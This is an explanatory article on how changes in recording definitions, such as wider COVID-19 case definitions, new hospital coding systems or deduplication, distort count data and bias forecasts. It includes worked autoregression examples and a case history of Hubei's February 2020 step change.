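# Forecasting when the recording definition changes: how the errors arise, and how to detect, correct and absorb them

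## What a recorded number measures and how its definition can change

Public agencies regularly publish counts, such as daily confirmed infections, weekly hospital admissions and monthly unemployment. Forecasters fit a model to past counts and extend it forward. Each count depends on the events themselves and on the recording definition, meaning the rules for what is counted, where, when and by whom. An agency may add symptoms to the list that makes a patient a case, open testing sites outside hospitals, or delete duplicate entries from its database. The counts then shift even though the events themselves have not changed, and forecasts based on the older numbers miss in the same direction until the model adjusts. Most of the evidence comes from epidemics, because infections are hard to observe and health agencies change the rules during outbreaks.

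### From events to records

For any day or week, a simple piece of accounting links the record to the world:

recorded count = true events × ascertainment rate + wrongly included records

The ascertainment rate is the share of true events that is recorded. Wrongly included records are false positives (a positive test in someone without the infection) and duplicates (one infection entered twice). The public normally sees only the recorded count, not the number of true events, the ascertainment rate or the number of wrongly included records.

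Events can drop out of the record at more than one point. *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* uses "under-ascertainment" only for people with symptoms who never contact a doctor, and "under-reporting" for people who do but whose illness the doctor misdiagnoses or fails to notify. The proportions remaining after each step multiply, so if half of all infected people seek care, and clinics diagnose and report one in five of those, the ascertainment rate is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The terms are used loosely, though, and Nightingale, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *The local burden of disease during the first wave*, apply "under-ascertainment" to the whole gap between confirmed cases and infections.

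The number of wrongly included records does not fall when the epidemic shrinks. Suppose 100,000 uninfected people take a test each day and one in a thousand gets a false positive, which adds 100 records a day. If 25% of true infections are recorded, a day with 10,000 infections produces 2,500 genuine records, and false positives make up about 4% of the total. With 200 infections there are only 50 genuine records, and false positives make up two thirds of the total.

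The accounting also glosses over time, since people test positive some days after they catch the virus. Colman, Puspitarani and colleagues (2023), in *Ascertainment rate of SARS-CoV-2 infections from healthcare and community testing*, handle this explicitly for the United Kingdom. Their equation is

θₓ I(x) = Σ_q Σ_τ C_q(x + τ) P_q(τ)

where I(x) is the number of people infected on day x, θₓ is the ascertainment rate for that day's infections, C_q(x + τ) is the number of positive tests of type q (laboratory or rapid) recorded τ days later, and P_q(τ) is the probability that someone who tests positive caught the virus τ days before. The right-hand side takes the recorded cases and moves each one back to its likely day of infection. To solve for θ, Colman and colleagues needed a measure of infection that did not depend on who came forward for a test, and they used the national survey that swabbed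 a random sample of the population. They found that testing picked up 20–40% of infections, depending on time and region. It picked up more in adults than in children, and more of the Delta variant than of Alpha. So the ascertainment rate can move even when the rules stand still.

### The record is what the forecast predicts

Fitting a model means adjusting its parameters until its output matches past recorded counts. This does not separate the number of true events from the ascertainment rate, the share of those events that get recorded. If 10,000 people a day catch an infection in one country and testing finds 10% of them, while 4,000 a day catch it in another and testing finds 25%, both countries publish 1,000 cases a day. A model fitted only to these counts forecasts published cases, and its forecast is the same for both countries.

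Some forecasters have said explicitly that they predict the recorded number. Jennifer Castle, Jurgen Doornik and David Hendry, Oxford econometricians who began publishing COVID-19 forecasts in March 2020, wrote on VoxEU that theirs were "of the next reports for the recording system then in use". The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered predictions from many teams, also targeted recorded numbers. It encouraged teams to train on the death counts compiled at Johns Hopkins University and scored their forecasts against the same counts, according to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*.

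A series that records only 10% of infections can still support a good forecast of next week's trend, as long as that share, the ascertainment rate, stays constant. If no records are wrongly included, the record's daily growth factor is the growth factor of true infections multiplied by that of the ascertainment rate. When the rate is constant, the second factor is one, and the record grows exactly as fast as the epidemic.

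Suppose the recording rate changes while true infections stay at 10,000 a day. At first, only hospitals test, and only patients ill enough to go there. They record 10% of infections, so the published figure is 1,000. The health service then adds community testing, and the combined system records 25% of infections. The published figure rises to 2,500, an increase of 150% with no change in true infections.

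Nightingale and colleagues estimated that England detected around 10% of infections in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and about 25% once community testing opened to everyone with symptoms, on 18 May 2020. The 25% estimate is uncertain (its 95% interval runs from 13% to 58%), and local estimates varied widely, from under 7% in Leicester to over 96% in Gloucester. Their weekly estimates had already settled between 25% and 30% by late April, when care home residents and staff, people over 65 and key workers could already get tests. The announced date of a change and the date the record starts to shift may therefore be weeks apart.

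### What a change can alter

The number of recorded cases depends on the case definition, the list of conditions a person must meet to count as a case. During the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, the Netherlands used narrower definitions than the World Health Organization (WHO). A later re-evaluation of the Dutch patients found 21 suspected and 2 probable cases under the WHO's latest definition, but 9 suspected and none probable under the Dutch one, according to *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* (Suthar, Schubert and colleagues, 2022). For deaths and hospital admissions, the choice is often between counting everyone who had the disease and counting only those whose death or admission it caused. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani point out in *Epidemic Tracking and Forecasting* that the ratio between these counts varies by age group and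 over time, so no constant factor converts one into the other.

A count also depends on where cases are recorded and which place they are assigned to. Some countries reported hospital cases only, while others added care homes. An agency can assign a patient to the county where they live or to the county of the hospital. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani give the example of Pittsburgh, whose county has 1.2 million people but whose hospitals treat patients from 13 counties with over 4 million. Switching from one convention to the other would change every county's series but not the regional total.

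The ascertainment rate, the share of infections recorded as confirmed cases, can rise with testing volume even if the definition of a confirmed case stays the same. This can happen when a government doubles the number of laboratories or lets people without symptoms book a test.

A count also depends on how the agency treats duplicates. According to *Web-Based COVID-19 Dashboards and Trackers in the United States*, some US states counted people tested and others counted specimens, so a patient with three swabs could add one or three to the total. Reinfection makes the problem harder, because an agency must decide whether a second positive result is a duplicate or a new case.

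A recorded number also depends on which date is assigned to each case. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani list five that US jurisdictions used: when the website showed the case, when the health authority received it, when the test was done, when the specimen was collected and when symptoms began. Switching from one to another moves cases between days without creating or removing any. Reporting periods can also vary in length. Fairchild, Tasseff and colleagues (2018), in *Epidemiological data challenges*, found that Poland reported influenza in four "weeks" a month whatever the month's length, which in May 2016 gave periods of 7, 8, 7 and 9 days. At a steady 100 cases a day, the last two reports of that month would show 700 and then 900 cases, a 29% rise due entirely to the longer reporting period.

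Suthar and colleagues collected the official COVID-19 case definitions in force on 1 January 2021 in the 25 countries with the most reported cases, which accounted for about 85% of the world's total. The WHO had issued model definitions at three levels of certainty (suspected, probable and confirmed), and 92% of the countries departed from them in some way.

| Rule | What the 25 countries did |
|---|---|
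| Suspected case | 24 had a definition; 23 of the 25 listed fever, 21 cough, 21 laboured breathing. 14 combined symptoms with exposure or travel, as the WHO did; 10 required symptoms alone |
| Probable case | 16 had a definition, 9 had none. 12 of the 16 drew on test or imaging evidence, symptoms and exposure together |
| Confirmed case | All 25 required a diagnostic test. 18 named PCR, which detects the virus's genetic material, and 10 of those also accepted antigen or antibody tests; 7 did not name a type of test |
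| Who could get a test | 8 set no symptom requirement; 8 tested people without symptoms only after exposure; 9 required symptoms |

These are the written rules, and Suthar and colleagues acknowledge that countries may have applied them unevenly. But even the strictest category, the confirmed case, covered different things in different countries, so a forecaster who trains one model on data from several countries is combining different quantities. *Data generation and modeling during COVID-19* (Nixon, Truelove and Gardner, 2026) reports a survey of 112 US data collectors, modellers and users of their results. A quarter of those who built the tools put the lack of standard definitions among their top five obstacles.

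### The marks a change leaves

A forecaster usually sees the change first as a pattern in the series and has to infer the cause. Opening community testing overnight causes a step change, a lasting jump in level. If testing expands a little every week, the result is gradual drift, which is harder to detect because no announcement marks it. *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020* estimates that the typical US state's ascertainment rate was about 13% in March to May 2020 and that the national rate was between 24% and 35% from September to the end of the year, though the estimates are sensitive to the fatality rate the model assumes. If infections had stayed level while the rate doubled over six months, recorded cases would have grown by about 2.7% a week, just as they might in a slowly growing epidemic.

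A one-off outlier is a single wrong or unusual value, after which the series returns to its old level. Many come from corrections that an agency records on the day it makes them. *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* (Doornik, Castle and Hendry, 2021) shows a spike of 4,445 deaths in New York State's series for May 2020, and negative daily counts elsewhere.

Changes in reporting schedule alter the weekly pattern instead. If an agency that records 2,500 cases a day stops publishing at weekends, the series shows zero on Saturday and Sunday and 7,500 on Monday, with the weekly total unchanged. Seven-day totals remove this pattern only if the schedule repeats every seven days. Some US locations reported every 14 days, and *Spatio-temporal stochastic graph-based learning for infectious disease forecasting* (2026) describes series that, for this sort of reason, kept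 oscillating after weekly aggregation.

*Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects* (Simpson, Lauren and colleagues, 2022) compared the Johns Hopkins COVID-19 case series for Middlesex County, Massachusetts, with the state's own. Johns Hopkins had spread a batch of probable cases over the preceding two months. When the state stopped counting antibody tests as evidence of a probable case, it removed 8,051 past cases statewide, and the county's Johns Hopkins series went negative for a day. From July 2021, the Johns Hopkins series showed zeros every weekend where the state's file had blanks. The state had published no data for those days, so the cumulative total did not change, and subtracting one day's total from the next gave zero new cases when the true number was unknown.

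### Restated histories and data versions

An agency that adopts a new definition can apply it from that day on, or go back and recalculate the past as well. A restated history is the outcome of recalculation: past values under the new definition, so that the published series shows no jump. In the example of 10,000 daily infections, with community testing starting on day 4, the choice looks like this:

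| Day | True infections | Published on day 3 | Published on day 5, new rule from day 4 only | Published on day 5, history restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 10,000 | – | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 10,000 | – | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Each of the last three columns is a data version, also called a vintage, which is the series as it stood on a given date before later revisions. Whichever policy the agency chooses, a forecast made on day 3 started from 1,000 and missed day 4 by about 1,500. Restating the data helps the next model but doesn't correct the forecast already issued. Not every agency can restate, either. Antibody-based cases are easy to delete from old files if the files note the type of test, but nobody can look up the people whom community testing would have found before it was introduced, so the 2,500 for days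 2 and 3 can only be an estimate.

Someone who downloads only the current data file cannot see earlier versions of its numbers. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University keeps those versions in its public store of epidemic data. Delphi's *Accessing versioned data* explains how to request a series "as of" a past date, and its *Work with archive objects and data revisions* distinguishes a snapshot, which holds the latest values available at one moment, from an archive, which holds the full version history. The default request returns the most recent version, which suits someone drawing a chart but misleads someone testing a forecasting method on past data.

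### Delay is a different problem

Past values also change because records arrive late. A laboratory sends Monday's results on Thursday, or an insurer processes a claim a month after the visit, and the count for the original day rises until it settles. Epidemiologists call this backfill. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes a situation report dated 1 August 2025 that used COVID-19 data up to 27 July and influenza data only up to 19 July. The report's 28-day forecasts therefore started five days before the report date for COVID-19 and thirteen days before it for influenza.

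If the definition stays fixed, waiting corrects a reporting delay, because the late records belong to the same population as the early ones. The final count is the one the agency would have published at once had every record arrived on time. Waiting does not correct a change of definition, because the 9,000 infections that hospital testing missed on day 3 will not arrive later. Delays also tend to be regular, so a statistical model with enough old versions of the data can predict the missing part. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani report that for many COVID-19 signals drawn from insurance claims, the median gap between first and final values exceeded 10%, and estimates typically came within 5% of the final value only after about 30 days. They found the spikes and drops in public health reports, which came from audits, corrections and cleared backlogs, much harder to predict.

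Both problems change past values in the data, which makes a method tested on the final version look better than it would have in real time. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) re-examines a Google system that appeared to beat the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The system's advantage was concentrated in cases where the last data point available at the time was later revised the most. A single forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28% of the total difference in score. The Google forecasts had used later data that already included the revisions, while the teams behind the combined forecast had worked in real time with the data then available.

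## How a change of definition turns into forecast errors

When an agency changes its recording definition without warning, every forecast already issued misses the resulting jump. Forecasts issued after the change are also wrong if the model still relies on the old records, and these errors do not average out. Their sign depends on the model. After an upward step, a model that returns to a long-run average forecasts too few cases, while one that extrapolates recent growth forecasts too many. A model that uses the redefined series to predict something else, such as deaths, is wrong too, even though the way deaths are recorded has not changed.

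### Forecasts that return to the old level

Many statistical models treat a series as fluctuating around a fixed level. The simplest is the first-order autoregression:

y(t) = μ + ρ(y(t−1) − μ) + noise

Here y(t) is the count on day t, μ is the long-run mean, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of one day's departure from the mean that carries over to the next. The noise averages zero. With μ = 1,000 and ρ = 0.8, a day with 1,100 cases gives a forecast of 1,080 for the next day and 1,064 for the day after. The forecast for h days ahead is μ + ρ^h(y(t) − μ), which approaches 1,000 as h grows.

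Suppose the agency widens its case definition and each day's count comes out 40% higher than the old rules would have given. Multiplying every term of the equation by 1.4 shows the effect: the mean rises from μ = 1,000 to μ* = 1,400 and the noise grows by 40%, but ρ stays at 0.8. The expected count h days ahead is now μ* + ρ^h(y(t) − μ*). A forecaster who has not updated the model still uses μ, so the expected forecast error (outcome minus forecast) is

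[μ* + ρ^h(y(t) − μ*)] − [μ + ρ^h(y(t) − μ)] = (1 − ρ^h)(μ* − μ)

Today's count cancels, so the expected error is the same on high days and low days. It grows with the horizon, because a longer forecast has more time to drift back towards 1,000:

| Days ahead | Forecast from a count of 1,400 | Expected outcome | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,320 | 1,400 | 80 |
| 2 | 1,256 | 1,400 | 144 |
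| 7 | 1,084 | 1,400 | 316 |
| 14 | 1,018 | 1,400 | 382 |

The first error is larger than any of these. On the last day under the old definition, the count is 1,000 and the forecast for the next day is 1,000. The agency then publishes 1,400, so the forecast is 400 short. Seven-day forecasts fall 400 short every day for the first week, because they were all made before the change. One-day forecasts then fall 80 short every day from the second day, and seven-day forecasts 316 short from the eighth.

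The error of 400 arises because a new counting rule takes full effect at once. If the infections themselves moved to a higher mean and followed the same equation, the count would rise gradually (1,080, then 1,144, then 1,195), and the one-day error would be 80 from the start.

Noise hides some of this from day to day. If the noise under the new definition has a standard deviation of 70, the one-day error is still positive on about 87% of days, and the typical (root mean square) error is 106, compared with 70 for a forecaster who knows the new mean. Several alarms for detecting a change are based on runs of errors with the same sign.

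The bias lasts until someone re-estimates μ, and re-estimating it from the whole history reduces the bias only slowly. With 100 days of records before the change and 30 after it, the average is 1,092, and seven-day forecasts are still about 243 too low.

Re-estimating ρ at the same time removes most of the bias, but only by accident. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, show that a shift left out of the model pushes the estimate of ρ towards 1, and as ρ approaches 1 the factor (1 − ρ^h) approaches zero. In the running example, refitting on 100 days from each side of the change gives a ρ of roughly 0.95. One-day forecasts then fall only about 8 short and seven-day forecasts about 47 short. But the refitted model carries ordinary noise forward for too long. If one day's count is 100 above the mean by chance, the forecast for a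 week later rises by 71 with the new ρ, compared with 21 with the old one.

The same paper gives a real example from monthly UK GDP. An autoregression fitted to 2019 and 2020, including the lockdown collapse, fitted those two years very badly but forecast 2021 and the first half of 2022 well. Adding seven indicator variables to mark the lockdown shifts and outliers gave a close fit to the past and very poor forecasts. The paper explores the explanation that the lockdowns changed the dynamics, ρ, as well as the level, while the indicators allowed only for the change in level. A new definition that multiplies every count by the same factor is easier to handle because it leaves ρ unchanged.

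### Why a shifted mean does more harm than a missing variable

The econometricians David Hendry and Michael Clements argue that leaving variables out of a model rarely causes forecast failure. By forecast failure they mean accuracy significantly worse than the forecaster had reason to expect, usually from the model's fit to past data. If they are right, such failures are unlikely to arise because an autoregression ignores weather, school holidays and nearly everything else that affects an epidemic.

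Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, give a short proof. Let the count depend on two predictors, z₁ and z₂, with averages κ₁ and κ₂:

y(t) = θ + β₁(z₁(t−1) − κ₁) + β₂(z₂(t−1) − κ₂) + noise

Because each bracket averages zero, θ is the mean of y. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know about z₂ and uses only θ and the first bracket. The error is then β₂(z₂ − κ₂) plus noise, which averages zero. If z₂ is temperature and each degree below normal adds 10 cases, the forecast is 50 cases too low on a day five degrees colder than normal and 50 too high on a day five degrees warmer. These errors are larger than necessary, but they were just as large in the past data, so the forecaster has already allowed for them.

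Now suppose the forecaster has the exact equation, with both predictors and every coefficient right, but θ changes to θ* on the day of the forecast. The average error becomes θ* − θ and stays there until the forecaster updates the estimate of θ. So describing the past perfectly doesn't prevent a model from failing, and a model that omits half the causes can keep working.

Changes in the slopes β₁ and β₂ do much less damage, since they multiply bracketed terms that average zero. The same is true of changes in the predictors' means, κ₁ and κ₂, as Castle and colleagues say, but only if the forecaster measures each predictor from its new mean. If the agency redefines the first predictor and its mean changes from κ₁ to κ₁*, a model that still subtracts κ₁ has an average error of −β₁(κ₁* − κ₁).

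The proof also shows that a missing variable becomes dangerous when its own mean shifts. The ascertainment rate is missing from any model fitted to counts alone. While the rate fluctuates around a stable average, ignoring it only makes forecasts less precise. Once a rule change moves that average, the mean of the recorded series moves with it.

Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, sort the sources of forecast error by whether they average out. The examples from case counts are added here:

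| Source of error | Does it average out? | Example in case counts |
|---|---|---|
| The mean shifts at or after the forecast date | No | The agency widens the case definition |
| A slope changes at or after the forecast date | Yes, if it multiplies terms that average zero | Cold weather starts to matter more |
| The model leaves out a shift in the past data | No | The fitted mean blends counts from before and after an old rule change |
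| The model has the wrong lags or predictors | Usually | The model uses one past day where two matter |
| The latest value is wrong | Only if the mistakes average zero | The first release always leaves out probable cases |
| The forecaster estimates coefficients from limited data | Roughly | A new disease has a short history |
| Noise | Yes | Chance variation in who seeks a test |

When a forecaster mixes data versions, a wrong latest value can look like a shift in the mean. Suppose the final series includes probable cases and averages 1,400, while the first release of each day's figure omits them and shows 1,000. A model fitted to the final series, with ρ = 0.8, starts from 1,000 and forecasts 1,400 + 0.8 × (1,000 − 1,400) = 1,080 for tomorrow. Tomorrow's final figure is 1,400, so the forecast is 320 too low. The seven-day forecast is only 84 too low. This error shrinks as the horizon lengthens,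 whereas the error from an outdated mean grows.

### Models that tie two series together

Economists often forecast several series jointly, using relations that hold in the long run. Consumption and income both grow, for instance, but the ratio between them tends to return to its usual value. Equilibrium-correcting models build this in, and the same structure suits epidemics, where hospital admissions tend to keep a fairly steady ratio to recorded cases. A weekly version for admissions is:

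Δa(t) = γ + α(c(t−1) − a(t−1) − μ) + noise

Here a and c are the logarithms of admissions and cases, Δa is the change in a over the week, γ is the usual growth, μ is the logarithm of the usual ratio of cases to admissions, and α is the share of any gap that closes each week. If cases are unusually high relative to admissions, the model forecasts a rise in admissions.

Suppose there are usually ten cases per admission, with α = 0.2, no underlying growth, 2,000 cases a week and 200 admissions. The agency then widens the case definition, which raises recorded cases to 2,800 but doesn't affect admissions. The long-run ratio is now 14, so the true μ has risen by ln 1.4, or 0.34. The old model still uses a ratio of ten, so it forecasts that admissions will close a fifth of this apparent gap by rising 7%, to 214. Admissions stay at 200, so the model forecasts 214 again the following week.

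Clements and Hendry's general result is that a shift from μ to μ* causes an average error of −α(μ* − μ) in every period for as long as the forecaster keeps the old μ. If the growth rate also shifts, from γ to γ*, the average error becomes (γ* − γ) − α(μ* − μ). The two parts could cancel, though Castle and colleagues think this unlikely. As before, even a model that was right for the past makes these errors, because its forecasts keep moving towards the old equilibrium however far the new one has moved. In the example, the forecast gets worse further ahead. If cases stay at 2,800, the four-week forecast is about 244 admissions.

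These errors are large compared with the changes such models normally predict. The ratio can jump by 40% in a week, while admissions may typically change by a few per cent. There would be no bias if the agency changed both series by the same factor, say by adding the same region to both counts, because the ratio would stay at ten.

The remedies remove the bias but lose some precision. They use recent changes in the series instead of the old mean. They are discussed again under methods that recover quickly after a change.

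### A step mistaken for growth

Short-term epidemic forecasts often assume no long-run mean and instead project the current growth rate forward. This suits a process that multiplies, but it means that a step up in the record caused by a new definition looks like growth.

Suppose an epidemic is flat at 1,000 recorded cases a day. The agency changes the definition on a Monday, and a week later the count is 1,400. A forecaster who compares the two days finds 40% growth in a week. Continuing that growth for two more weeks gives a forecast of 1,400 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2,740 cases a day. The epidemic is still flat, so the recorded count is 1,400. The autoregression above would have forecast 1,018 for the same day, so the same change in definition produces one forecast that is much too low and another that is nearly double the outcome.

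Smoothing reduces the false growth but makes it last longer. With a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the last 14 daily counts, estimated growth peaks at about 29% a week, when half the window lies on each side of the change, and the two-week forecast is then about 2,490. A 28-day window lowers the peak to about 13% a week, but the step stays in the window for 27 days instead of 13.

The reproduction number is open to the same mistake. It is the average number of people each infected person infects, and a value above 1 means the epidemic is growing. Germany's public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, calculated it directly from case counts. As Doornik and colleagues set out, the institute divided the cases of the last four days by those of the four days before, on the assumption that people stay infectious for four days:

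R(t) = [i(t) + i(t−1) + i(t−2) + i(t−3)] / [i(t−4) + i(t−5) + i(t−6) + i(t−7)]

where i(t) is the number of new cases on day t. To remove the weekly reporting pattern, the institute also suggested a version that divides the last seven days' cases by those of the seven days ending four days earlier. In the flat epidemic, with day 1 as the first day under the new definition, the two ratios run as follows:

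| Day | Four-day ratio | Seven-day ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| 7 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The true value is 1 throughout. The four-day ratio peaks at 1.4 and returns to 1 on day 8, while the seven-day ratio has a lower peak and returns to 1 on day 11. Multiplying the values four days apart gives 1.4 in both columns (1.10 × 1.27 in one, 1.23 × 1.14 in the other), so smoothing spreads out the false growth without reducing its total.

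The error in the ratio is temporary, but a forecast issued on day 4 projects it forward. A reproduction number of 1.4 with a four-day cycle means 40% more cases every four days, which gives about 4,500 cases a day after two weeks. If a narrower definition cuts the count from 1,400 to 1,000, the four-day ratio falls to 0.71 and a stable epidemic appears to be dying out. If testing expands a little each week, the ratio stays slightly above 1 for as long as the expansion lasts.

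### Predictors that change their meaning

Forecasts of deaths can go wrong in the same way as the admissions forecast, when a predictor is redefined but the outcome is not. Doornik and colleagues divide each day's deaths by the cases recorded 14 days earlier, and suggest that this ratio could be a basis for forecasting deaths because it changes fairly slowly. With 1,000 cases and 20 deaths a day, the ratio is 2%. If a wider definition raises cases to 1,400 a day by including infections that previously went uncounted, the forecast for two weeks later is 28 deaths a day, although the actual number is still 20. During those two weeks, deaths are still divided by cases recorded under the old definition, so the ratio stays at 2% and the error goes undetected. In the real data the ratio fell steadily in the early months of the pandemic, and Doornik and colleagues name the gradual expansion of testing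 as one possible reason.

Hospital records are a harder case, because models there use hundreds of recorded items at once. Staff decide what to measure and when, and those decisions carry information. If doctors order a certain blood test only for patients who look very ill, having a result on file predicts death. If the hospital then starts testing everyone, that link disappears, although the result itself is as informative about the patient as before. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) formally defines this problem as a change in the pattern of recording while the distribution of patients' true characteristics, and the way outcomes depend on them, stay the same. The change in recording alters the relation between what is on file and what happens to the patient.

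The classic case comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, whose intensive care records are a standard research dataset. In 2008 the hospital replaced its CareVue record system with MetaVision, and nearly every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, 2019) obtained the true year of each of 21,877 intensive care stays, which is hidden in the public data. They used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. Every year they retrained on all earlier years and tested on the next.

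The accuracy measure is AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year to any later one, both with the original item codes and with the codes grouped by concept. The 181 codes were grouped into 68 concepts using clinicians' knowledge, so that both heart-rate codes counted as heart rate.

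| Model | Largest fall in AUROC, original codes | Largest fall, grouped concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network that models missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With the original codes, the column for item 220045 is empty before 2008, so the model learns no useful weight for it. Afterwards the column for item 211 is empty, and the model calculates risk from filler values. Retraining each year did not help most models quickly, because old records still dominated the training data. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new records. Most earlier work on these data had shuffled the years together, which makes models look more accurate than they would be in use. When Nestor and colleagues shuffled the years, the random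 forest scored 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 when they tested it on future years.

Grouping the codes fixes the change of labels, but it is less clear whether it also fixes a change in the categories themselves. In 2015 US hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which raised the number of diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used 239,246 admissions to the same Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019 and mapped both sets of codes to common chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. They trained a separate model of hospital mortality on each year and tested it on every year. Even with the common chapters, models generally did better on years that used the same revision as their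 training data than on years that used the other. Some chapters shrank and others grew at the switch because diagnoses and procedures had moved between them, while the share of patients who died stayed stable.

That study has two weaknesses. The dataset blurs admission dates to protect privacy, so the assigned year may be off by one, and the apparent break falls in 2014. To test the link between data and accuracy, the researchers sorted the 12 years into two groups, once by the data and once by the models' scores, and checked that the groups matched. But a gradual drift in medical practice could also split the years into an early and a late group. The changes in particular chapters are better evidence that the coding is responsible.

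Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, followed models that predict suicide attempts from the records of Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts. They too grouped diagnosis codes into broader categories. Tested on patients from 2020, a model trained on all data up to 2019 had an AUROC of 0.888, and one trained on data up to 2015 had 0.824. The older model had lost about a sixth of its margin over chance. Models lose accuracy over time even when coding doesn't change, so some of that loss would have happened anyway. Averaged over all years, though, the same kind of model lost 5% of its margin after two years and 12% after eight, so losing a sixth in four years is fast.

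An overall score can also hide larger drops in performance for some groups of patients. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* examined shifts in the data for two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart strain) and D-dimer (a marker of clotting). Both shifts lowered the model's AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The BNP shift lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

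Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, separated patients' measurements from staff's recording habits. After matching variables across databases by hand, Pike trained mortality models on 7,762 MetaVision patients from a Boston hospital. One version used summaries of how each patient's vital signs and laboratory values changed over 48 hours, and another added when and how often staff took the measurements. The summaries improved predictions wherever Pike tested them, including on 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals. Adding timing and frequency helped with later patients at the Boston hospital, but gave no clear benefit at the other hospitals and made predictions slightly worse when each hospital counted equally.

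The differences were far smaller than the collapse in the Nestor study, which suggests that carefully matching variables removes most of the damage from a new record system. Timing information also helped in the other direction, when models were trained on the many-hospital data and tested in Boston. This may be because the models had learned from a wider range of recording habits, but differences between the patients could also explain it.

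Pike then simulated a change in recording by randomly deleting three quarters of the measurements from the test patients' files. The model with timing information became worse than the one without it. Retraining on equally thinned records made it the better model again, but the retrained model did worse than the original on complete records. Staff do not skip measurements at random, so a hospital that cut back on monitoring could see a different result.

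## Recording changes in epidemic data since 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies changed their counting rules while several teams were publishing new forecasts every few days, so we can trace a change from its announcement to the forecast errors. The table lists five changes from 2020.

| Date | Series | What changed | Effect on the published figures | Earlier values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
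| 13 February | New cases, China | Hubei province began to count doctors' diagnoses as well as positive tests | 13,332 extra cases in one day | No change |
| 29 April | Deaths, UK | England began to count deaths outside hospital | Total up 17% | England's health agency recalculated them |
| 6 May | Deaths, New York State, in *New York Times*, data | The newspaper redefined its state figures | Total up 32% overnight | No change at first |
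| 2 July | Cases, UK | Statisticians began to count each person only once | Total down by 30,302 | The agency revised some of them |
| 12 August | Deaths, UK | England stopped counting deaths more than 28 days after a positive test | Total down 12% | The agency recalculated them |

### Hubei: a backlog on top of a step

Until 12 February 2020, China counted a patient as a confirmed case only after a positive laboratory test. Hubei, the province at the centre of the outbreak, lacked the laboratory capacity to do this, according to *Disease burden and clinical severity of the first pandemic wave of COVID-19*. From 12 February, Hubei also counted suspected patients whose chest images showed pneumonia. In China Services Info's *Feb 13 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China*, officials said the change would let these patients get the standard treatment for confirmed cases sooner.

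The national count of new cases rose from 2,015 on 11 February to 15,151 the next day, according to *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China*. The WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 12 February, which did not yet include the jump, listed 2,022 new cases in China. McArthur, Sakthivel and colleagues (2020), in *Review of Burden, Clinical Definitions, and Management of COVID-19 Cases*, attribute an increase of more than 15,000 cases to the new definition, but that is the whole day's count. Of those cases, 13,332 were clinically diagnosed, and the remaining 1,820 or so had positive tests. The count under the old definition therefore fell by about 10%, while the reported total rose more than sevenfold.

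Roosa, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Short-term Forecasts of the COVID-19 Epidemic in Guangdong and Zhejiang, China*, thought that most of the 13,332 patients had probably fallen ill days or weeks before they were counted. The WHO asked China when the cases had occurred and whether doctors had reclassified patients already listed as suspected cases. Meanwhile, it continued to publish only laboratory-confirmed cases.

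A day later the WHO began to list the two kinds of case separately, reporting 1,998 new laboratory-confirmed cases and 3,095 new clinically diagnosed ones. The count under the new definition was 8.3 times the count under the old one on the first day and 2.5 times on the second. A forecaster who took the first day's ratio as the bridging factor (the estimated ratio between counts under the new and old definitions) would have expected more than three times as many cases on the second day as were reported. Even the ratio of 2.5 may include some backlog. Hubei dropped the clinical definition after a week, so the series stepped down again. The official daily figures kept the spike, and researchers later had to rebuild the epidemic curve from other records.

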